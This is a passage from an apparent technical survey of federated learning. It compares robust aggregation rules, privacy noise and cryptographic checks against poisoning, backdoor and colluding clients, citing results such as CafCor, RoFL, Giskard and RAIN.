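Stronger privacy gives such attackers more influence too. In the protocol that Du and colleagues use as their main example, the true numbers lie between −1 and 1, but a report can be as high as 4.1 at ε = 1 and 40 at ε = 0.1. Their defence estimates how many attackers there are, which way they are pushing and what values they send, then removes their combined effect from the average without trying to identify individual attackers.

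### The evidence on independent attackers is thin

To measure the value of coordination, an experiment should vary whether the attackers communicate and keep their number, goal and kind of attack the same. None of the following three studies does this.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated four airlines that jointly train a model to predict how many more operating cycles an engine will last. In one test, two of the four multiply their honest updates by −10. Mitra and colleagues call these attackers coordinated, but each computes its own update without sharing anything with the other. The table shows the typical prediction error in cycles:

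| Attackers | Plain average | Trimmed mean or median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| One of four | 84.0 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| Two of four | 84.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |

The second attacker defeated the trimmed mean and the median because there were so few clients. With four clients, both rules average the two middle values, so if two attackers push in the same direction, the average always includes a value from one of them. The test therefore shows what happens when half the clients attack, but not whether sharing information would have made the attack worse. When two of six clients were attackers, the median's error was only 37.3, while the trimmed mean's was still 84.0. Krum did well on average with four clients, although its error varied greatly between runs and its proof doesn't cover such a small group.

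Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, come closer to a direct comparison. They designed an attack in which malicious clients never communicate during training and don't know the server's aggregation rule. They compared it with four earlier attacks in which the malicious clients share their updates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack cost on CIFAR-10, with 50 clients, 20 percent of them malicious:

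| Rule | Independent attackers | Most damaging of the four colluding attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.5 | 72.2 |
| Median | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 8.7 |

Across the study's six datasets, the independent attack usually did the most damage, so a designer can't assume that attackers are harmless because they don't communicate. But the attacks differ in more than communication, and a colluding version of the new attack might do even more harm. Though called independent, the attackers in the paper's main scenario are phones infected by the same malware, so they share a goal and a method before training begins.

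Attackers with different goals may get in one another's way. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested up to eight attackers who each planted their own backdoor. The average success rate of the backdoors changed as follows:

| Image dataset | One attacker | Eight attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% |
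| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest dataset, the backdoors almost completely failed, but the model's ordinary accuracy also fell from about 53 to 38 percent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the model may have been too small to learn so many tasks at once. On the other datasets, most of the backdoors still worked, so conflicting goals are not a reliable defence.

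These attackers took part in every round, and each round had only ten clients, so eight attackers would have made up most of the clients. The study has no test of eight attackers with a shared goal, so it can't separate the effect of conflicting goals from the effect of having more attackers.

### One person with many identities

The main objection to assuming uncoordinated attackers is that one person may control all of them. In a Sybil attack, for example, someone who runs 1,000 fake accounts can coordinate them without extra effort. Du and colleagues treat Sybil attacks and collusion as the same threat because a single attacker can control a whole network of hacked devices.

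Mouri and colleagues argue that large-scale coordination is impractical. They estimate that an attacker would need to control about 200,000 phones in a system with a million clients and keep them all in contact. Firewalls might detect the traffic, and shutting down the server that directs the attack could stop it. These are good reasons to doubt that so many phones could exchange data in every round. But an attacker who can install malware on 200,000 phones can include a common plan in it, and the paper's own results show that such a plan may be enough.

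Assuming that clients don't coordinate is therefore reasonable only if the company can check that they belong to different people and are not running the same malicious software. The first check is easy for five hospitals that have signed a contract, but hard for an app that anyone can install. Even hospitals may share a software supplier, and an attacker who compromised it could control several of them.

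### Clients who game the system

Some clients want to benefit unfairly from the model rather than ruin it. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of competing companies that train a recommendation system together, one of which plants a backdoor to promote its own products. *Power to the Clients* describes "dictator clients", who want to erase everyone else's contribution so that the model learns only from their data. The model may still be accurate overall, so a test of average accuracy could miss the problem. The paper also covers cases where several dictators cooperate, compete or deceive one another.

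Clients may also target the measure that determines their reward. If a group of banks pays each member according to how much its updates improve a test score, a member can train for that test without making the model any better at detecting fraud. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, propose three quantities to describe such systems:

- The manipulability index is the most a client can raise its score for each unit of harm to the model's real usefulness.
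- The price of gaming is the usefulness lost when a given share of clients game the score.
- The price of cooperation is the net effect of clients forming coalitions, which may be good or bad.

The last quantity allows for coalitions that help everyone, for example by sharing data. A worst-case analysis treats every coalition as an attack, so a system designed around it may also prevent useful cooperation.

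Incentives can deter clients of this kind but may have no effect on a saboteur. If gaming the score earns a bank $10,000 and audits catch it one time in 20, a penalty above about $200,000 would make gaming unprofitable on average. Kim and colleagues also recommend keeping part of the test secret and concentrating audits on the clients with the most opportunity to cheat. They warn that if penalties are too harsh, some honest members may leave for fear of being punished for innocent mistakes, which makes the model less useful and may lead others to leave too.

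Their evidence comes from simplified simulations and one experiment with images of clothing, so it doesn't show how real companies would respond. Audits also conflict with privacy, because secure aggregation hides the individual updates that an auditor would want to inspect. Robust aggregation can limit a self-interested client's influence on the model, but it can't stop the client from earning a reward it doesn't deserve.

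## Malicious clients and an untrusted server together

To filter out bad updates, a server has to compare clients' updates with one another. Clients who don't trust the server have to hide their updates from it, and the usual ways of hiding them make filtering harder. Defending against malicious clients and a curious server at once can therefore reduce performance by more than the two defences do separately. How much more depends largely on whether clients can share secrets that the server doesn't know.

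### Why noise makes filtering fail

Suppose 95 honest clients send values close to 10 for one parameter, typically differing by about 1, and five attackers send 20. The server can easily spot the attackers. But under local differential privacy, each honest client might add noise with a standard deviation of 10. About 15 of the honest values would then exceed 20, so the attackers would no longer stand out. The attackers raise the average by 0.5. The noise moves it by about 1, but in a random direction each round, while the attackers push it the same way every time. They can also do this to every other parameter at once.

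A trusted server avoids the problem by filtering first and adding noise afterwards. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that privacy and robustness can even help each other in that setting, but proves that they conflict when the server is curious.

Shuffling also makes filtering harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAIN* that filters rely on either the distances between updates or each client's record in earlier rounds. Local noise distorts the distances, and the shuffler removes the identities the server would need to keep a record.

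### The three-way trade-off

The 2023 result concerns n clients, of whom up to f are malicious. Each client holds m examples and protects each example with budget ε, and the model has d parameters. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the training error of any algorithm that is both private and robust must be at least

d/(nm²ε²) + (f/n) · 1/(m²ε²) + (f/n) · G².

The first term is the error from privacy alone, and the last is the error from robustness alone, where G measures how much honest clients' data differ. The middle term appears only when a system needs both privacy and robustness.

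The proof of the middle term relies on the server not knowing which clients are honest. Suppose f clients hold only the value −1, one client holds private data, and the rest hold only +1. Any group of n − f clients might be the honest group, so the server's answer must be close to the average of every such group. An answer that accurate also reveals the average of the private data, with a squared error only about n/f times the server's. Under the privacy constraint, no one can estimate that average with a squared error below about 1/(m²ε²), so the server's squared error must be at least about f/(nm²ε²).

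The middle term is f/d times the first. For a model with 431,080 parameters and five attackers, that is about 1/86,000, so the unavoidable conflict adds very little error compared with local noise. Common robust rules such as the median do much worse. The best error bound that Allouah and colleagues give for them multiplies the middle term by d, which makes that term five times the first in this example.

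Their own rule, SMEA, avoids the extra factor, but it requires examining every possible group of n − f clients. With 100 clients, there are about 75 million groups if five clients are malicious and 17 trillion if ten are. The proof of the lower bound also covers only a narrow range of ε. For 100 clients with 100 examples each, ε must be below about 0.008. A different proof technique would remove this condition but give a slightly weaker bound.

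The trade-off concerns training error, and error on new data can behave differently. In the attack on SMEA described in the previous section, attackers watch for a change in one honest example and switch tactics when they see it. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that enough local noise stops attackers from noticing the change. Adding noise widens the gap between training error and error on new data until the noise reaches that level, and narrows it after that.

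### Noise that cancels between clients

Even with an ideal filter, local noise leaves a large error. In 2025 Allouah and colleagues published CafCor, an algorithm that reduces this error and replaces SMEA with a rule that a server can compute quickly. It works as follows:

1. Before training, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random seed through encrypted messages that the server can't read.
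2. In each round, every client computes an update and shrinks it to a length of at most C.
3. Each pair generates the same noise from its seed. One of the two adds it and the other subtracts it.
4. Each client adds some independent noise, averages the result with its earlier updates and sends it to the server.
5. The server filters the noisy updates and combines them.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 9. The shared noise is 6 for A and B, −4 for A and C, and 7 for B and C.

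| Client | Value | Shared noise | Independent noise | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 − 4 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| B | 5 | −6 + 7 | −0.3 | 5.7 |
| C | 9 | 4 − 7 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Total | 17 | 0 | 0.3 | 17.3 |

Secure aggregation uses pairwise masks in a similar way, but they make each message look completely random. CafCor's noise is normally distributed and limited in size, so a very large malicious update still stands out.

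Secret-based local differential privacy (SecLDP) requires everything the clients send to be (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to one client's entire dataset, even if the server learns a specified set of secrets. If the server learns every secret, SecLDP is the same as local differential privacy. CafCor's main SecLDP guarantee covers the case where all f malicious clients tell the server their secrets.

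### What colluding clients reveal

If C colludes with the server in the example, the server can subtract the noise that C shared with A and B. The messages from A and B add up to 11.1, of which 3 is noise shared with C. Subtracting it leaves 8.1, and their true total is 8. The noise that A and B share with each other still hides their separate values, but only the independent noise hides their total.

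If C keeps its secrets, the server is left with 11.1 and doesn't know how much of it is noise. The noise shared with C now gives the protection that the independent noise would have given. Allouah and colleagues prove that clients can leave out the independent noise if at least one malicious client doesn't collude.

Relying on this result in practice would be unwise. If all three clients are honest, the shared noise cancels and the server learns the exact total, 17. The same can happen if C poisons its data but adds the shared noise as instructed, because the proof covers only the honest clients' messages. Without independent noise, privacy would therefore depend on having an attacker who neither helps the server nor follows the protocol.

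CafCor's gain comes entirely from noise that cancels when the clients' messages are added together. The individual messages are no less noisy than in the local model. With 100 clients, five of whom collude, the privacy formula requires each piece of noise to have about 1/48 of the variance of local noise, if the shared and independent pieces are equally large. Each client adds 100 such pieces, so its message has about twice the noise variance it would have in the local model. The server therefore still has to find malicious updates among very noisy ones.

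### Filtering in the worst direction

The filter, called CAF, looks for a direction in which the updates vary unusually much:

1. It gives every update a weight of 1 and computes the average.
2. It finds the direction in which the weighted updates vary most.
3. It lowers the weight of each update according to its squared distance from the average in that direction. The furthest update gets a weight of zero.
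4. It repeats this until the total weight falls below n − 2f.
5. It returns the average from the step at which the largest variance was smallest.

Attackers who push in the same direction add variance along that direction, while privacy noise spreads across all directions. Suppose 100 clients each add noise with a variance of 1 to every one of a million parameters. The variance summed over all parameters is a million, but the variance in the single direction where it is largest is only about 10,000.

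A trimmed mean can't use this difference because it treats each parameter separately. Attackers can shift every parameter by an amount that looks normal for that parameter, and a million small shifts add up to a large one. The worst-case error of the trimmed mean therefore depends on the total variance, while CAF's depends on the variance in the worst direction, which is about n times smaller for large models.

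The table compares the leading terms of the squared error when each client's whole dataset is protected. It leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the error caused by differences between clients' data. The local and central rows assume no attackers.

| Method | Leading term | Share of the local figure, with n = 100 and f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Local noise | d/(nε²) | 100% |
| CafCor with a trimmed mean | fd/(nε²) | 500% |
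| CafCor | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 6% |
| Central noise | d/(n²ε²) | 1% |

CafCor comes close to the central model only when there are few attackers. If 10 percent of clients are malicious, its leading term stays at about a tenth of the local model's however many clients there are, while the central model's keeps shrinking relative to the local model's as the number of clients grows. If the trained model has fewer parameters than there are clients, another term, of order f/(nε²), dominates.

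### Results on small image tasks

Allouah and colleagues tested CafCor with 100 clients on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). The malicious clients used an attack called A Little Is Enough, which keeps harmful updates within the normal variation of honest ones. All honest clients had similar data.

With five malicious clients that did not share their secrets with the server, CafCor reached 83 percent accuracy on MNIST and 72 percent on Fashion-MNIST, the same as a central system without attackers. When the malicious clients colluded with the server, accuracy fell by 8 points on MNIST and hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST. Training with local noise reached just over 30 percent accuracy. With ten malicious clients, CafCor was slightly less accurate than the central system, and collusion reduced its accuracy further.

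A separate test compared the filters, using noise at the level of the central model. When five of the 15 clients were attackers who mislabelled their MNIST data, CAF reached about 90 percent accuracy, while the trimmed mean, the median and a related rule reached at most just over 50 percent. Multi-Krum matched CAF in one test on Fashion-MNIST but did much worse in others.

These results show that cancelling noise and a suitable filter can work together, but the privacy budgets were very large. On MNIST, ε was 27.8 with five attackers and 26.4 with ten, and on Fashion-MNIST it was 39.6. By the formula for guessing attacks given earlier, an ε of 26.4 would let an attacker guess a random nine-digit number correctly up to 99.7 percent of the time. The proved error rates also don't apply to these budgets, because they require ε to be below ln(1/δ), which was 9.2 in these tests. Accuracy was also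 modest compared with ordinary training, which reaches about 99 percent on MNIST.

### Dropouts, fake clients and a dishonest server

CafCor assumes that every client takes part in every round. If a client drops out, the noise it shares with the others no longer cancels. Because that noise is limited in size, it doesn't ruin the total as a missing mask does in secure aggregation. Each dropout leaves about as much noise as a malicious client that withholds its share. With five attackers and ten dropouts among 100 clients, the leading term would rise from about 6 to 16 percent of its value under local differential privacy.

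Sharing seeds is easy in small groups. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs to exchange seeds only once. A million phones would form about 500 billion pairs, and the two phones in a pair would rarely take part in the same round. The design therefore suits groups of hospitals or banks much better than the users of a phone keyboard.

The server must also follow the protocol. If it could create fake clients, it would know all the secrets they share with real ones. In the example with 100 clients, a real client whose 99 partners were all fake would be protected by only 1/48 of the noise variance that the local model requires. So, as with secure aggregation, someone other than the server has to check that clients are real.

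CafCor's proof, like most in this field, assumes that the gradients of the training loss never exceed a fixed length, which isn't true even of simple quadratic losses. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) combines clipping with two kinds of averaging over time and proves that training converges without this assumption.

### How much a trusted server would still gain

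Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, studied the same problem with a trusted server. The leading privacy terms of their algorithm are

d/(n²ε²) + fd/(n³ε²).

With 100 clients and five attackers, the attackers increase this part of the error by 5 percent, whereas in CafCor they multiply it by six. Xiang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better for strongly convex losses.

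Their algorithm uses the trimmed mean, which performs badly in CafCor but works here because the server trims the updates before adding noise, so the noise can't hide malicious updates. Changing one honest client's update then moves the result by only about 1/n as much, so the server can add correspondingly less noise. The server also mixes every update with the previous noisy result, which further reduces each client's influence in a single round.

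Xiang and colleagues tested both algorithms with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, where each client held images from only two of ten classes. CafCor was among the most accurate methods without privacy noise, but it was less accurate than the new algorithm once noise was added. The two algorithms assume different levels of trust, however. With 250 attackers, the leading term in CafCor's formula is about a quarter of the local one, so a system with a trusted server should do much better.

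They also criticize the amount of computation CafCor needs, which grows with d³ in the basic version of the filter. The tests in the CafCor paper used a faster version, whose computation grows in proportion to f·n·d·log d.

Nobody knows whether CafCor's error is the lowest possible without a trusted server. Pathegama, Avasarala and colleagues (2026) give some reason to hope for lower error in *Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost*. They proved that users can correlate the noise they add so that a sum is almost as accurate as in the central model, even with δ = 0. Each user's value stays protected even if the server learns every other user's data and noise. But they assume that all users follow the protocol, and leave open how users could generate such noise without anyone learning too much about it.

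### Checking updates without seeing them

Clients can instead use cryptography to hide their updates completely, with zero-knowledge proofs to show that the updates meet some condition, usually a limit on size. A size limit gives the same protection as norm bounding. Privacy noise can then go into the total, where it doesn't interfere with the check.

In *RoFL* (2021), the server needed 19 to 20 seconds to check each client's proofs for an update with 262,000 parameters. For 1,000 clients, that is more than five hours of computing per round, and the time grows in proportion to model size.

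Checking a random sample of the parameters is much faster. RoFL assumes that a harmful update must exceed the limit in at least 0.5 percent of its parameters, and allows a one-in-100-million chance of missing it. That works out to a sample of about 3,700 parameters, or 1.4 percent of the total. Sampling works only when the limit applies to each parameter separately, because the total length of an update depends on all of them.

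Proofs can also increase communication. *PINE* (2023) reports that when clients split their updates between servers, an earlier implementation with proofs sent at least 16 times as much data as splitting the updates without them. In Armadillo, the single-server protocol described earlier, clients prove that no parameter of their update exceeds a limit. Ma and colleagues explain that an approximate proof isn't enough on its own, since it may accept values somewhat above the limit.

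*PINE* cites studies in which limiting the size of updates was effective against many realistic poisoning attacks, but the limit hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks in the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) extends the proofs to robust aggregation. Clients scale their update to a standard length, round its parameters to whole numbers, and commit to every one. They round because proofs about ordinary decimal arithmetic would take too much computation. To stop one client from submitting several updates, the paper suggests a type of group signature that exposes repeated submissions, because checking clients against a public list of keys would reveal who takes part in each round.

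### Running the filter under encryption

Several parties can also run a robust rule by secure computation, so that nobody sees the individual updates. Most rules need many comparisons, which are slow in this form. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *Giskard*, judge CAF too expensive for this purpose because it repeatedly searches for the direction of greatest variance. They compute a median by counting instead:

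1. The parties start with a range that contains all possible values and take its midpoint.
2. Each party compares its own value with the midpoint and secretly shares a 1 if the value is no larger, or a 0 otherwise.
3. Small committees check that every answer is a 0 or a 1, and add up the answers without seeing them.
4. A final committee adds noise and publishes the count.
5. If more than half the values are at or below the midpoint, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

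A malicious party can change each count by at most 1, and noise is added only after the committees have summed the answers. The system tolerates up to a quarter of the parties being malicious. In tests with up to a million participants, the busiest party sent close to 1,000 times less data than in the nearest competing design.

The noise is a problem in small groups because the system publishes a separate count for every parameter at every step of the search. For the model in CafCor's tests, with 30 rounds of training and ten steps per search, that is about 129 million counts. Under Touat and colleagues' formula, an ε of about 8 would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 8,000 to each count. That is less than 1 percent of a million participants, but it would overwhelm a count of 100 hospitals. Another problem is that the result is a median, which can ignore people with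 unusual data even when nobody attacks.

RAIN uses two servers that don't collude. Each client adds noise to its update and sends only the sign of each parameter, split between the servers. The servers shuffle the updates and give more weight to those whose signs agree with a reference direction, which they compute from about 100 public examples. This reference kept accuracy above 80 percent even when most clients were malicious. At ε = 10, RAIN reached 87.6 percent on MNIST, compared with 80.6 percent for the best earlier shuffled system.

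That is better than CafCor's 83 percent at a much larger ε, though the tests differ in other ways. The costs in the table below also come from different tests.

| System | Main trust assumption | How it limits bad updates | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CafCor | The server follows the protocol, and honest clients keep their seeds secret | Filters noisy updates | One seed per pair of clients, and no heavy cryptography during training |
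| RoFL | One server, which learns only the total | Limits the size of each update | 19 to 20 seconds per client for 262,000 parameters, much less with sampling |
| Giskard | At most a quarter of the parties are malicious | Computes a median | Close to 1,000 times less data for the busiest party than the nearest competitor |
| RAIN | Two servers don't collude, and the public examples are suitable | Compares signs with a reference | Up to 90 times less communication than earlier shuffled systems |

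CafCor lets a few dozen hospitals that can't agree on a second server avoid the most resource-intensive cryptography, but its tests don't show that it can provide strong privacy in such a small group. A company with millions of users has more options because it can spread the noise over many people and may be able to pay for an independent second server.
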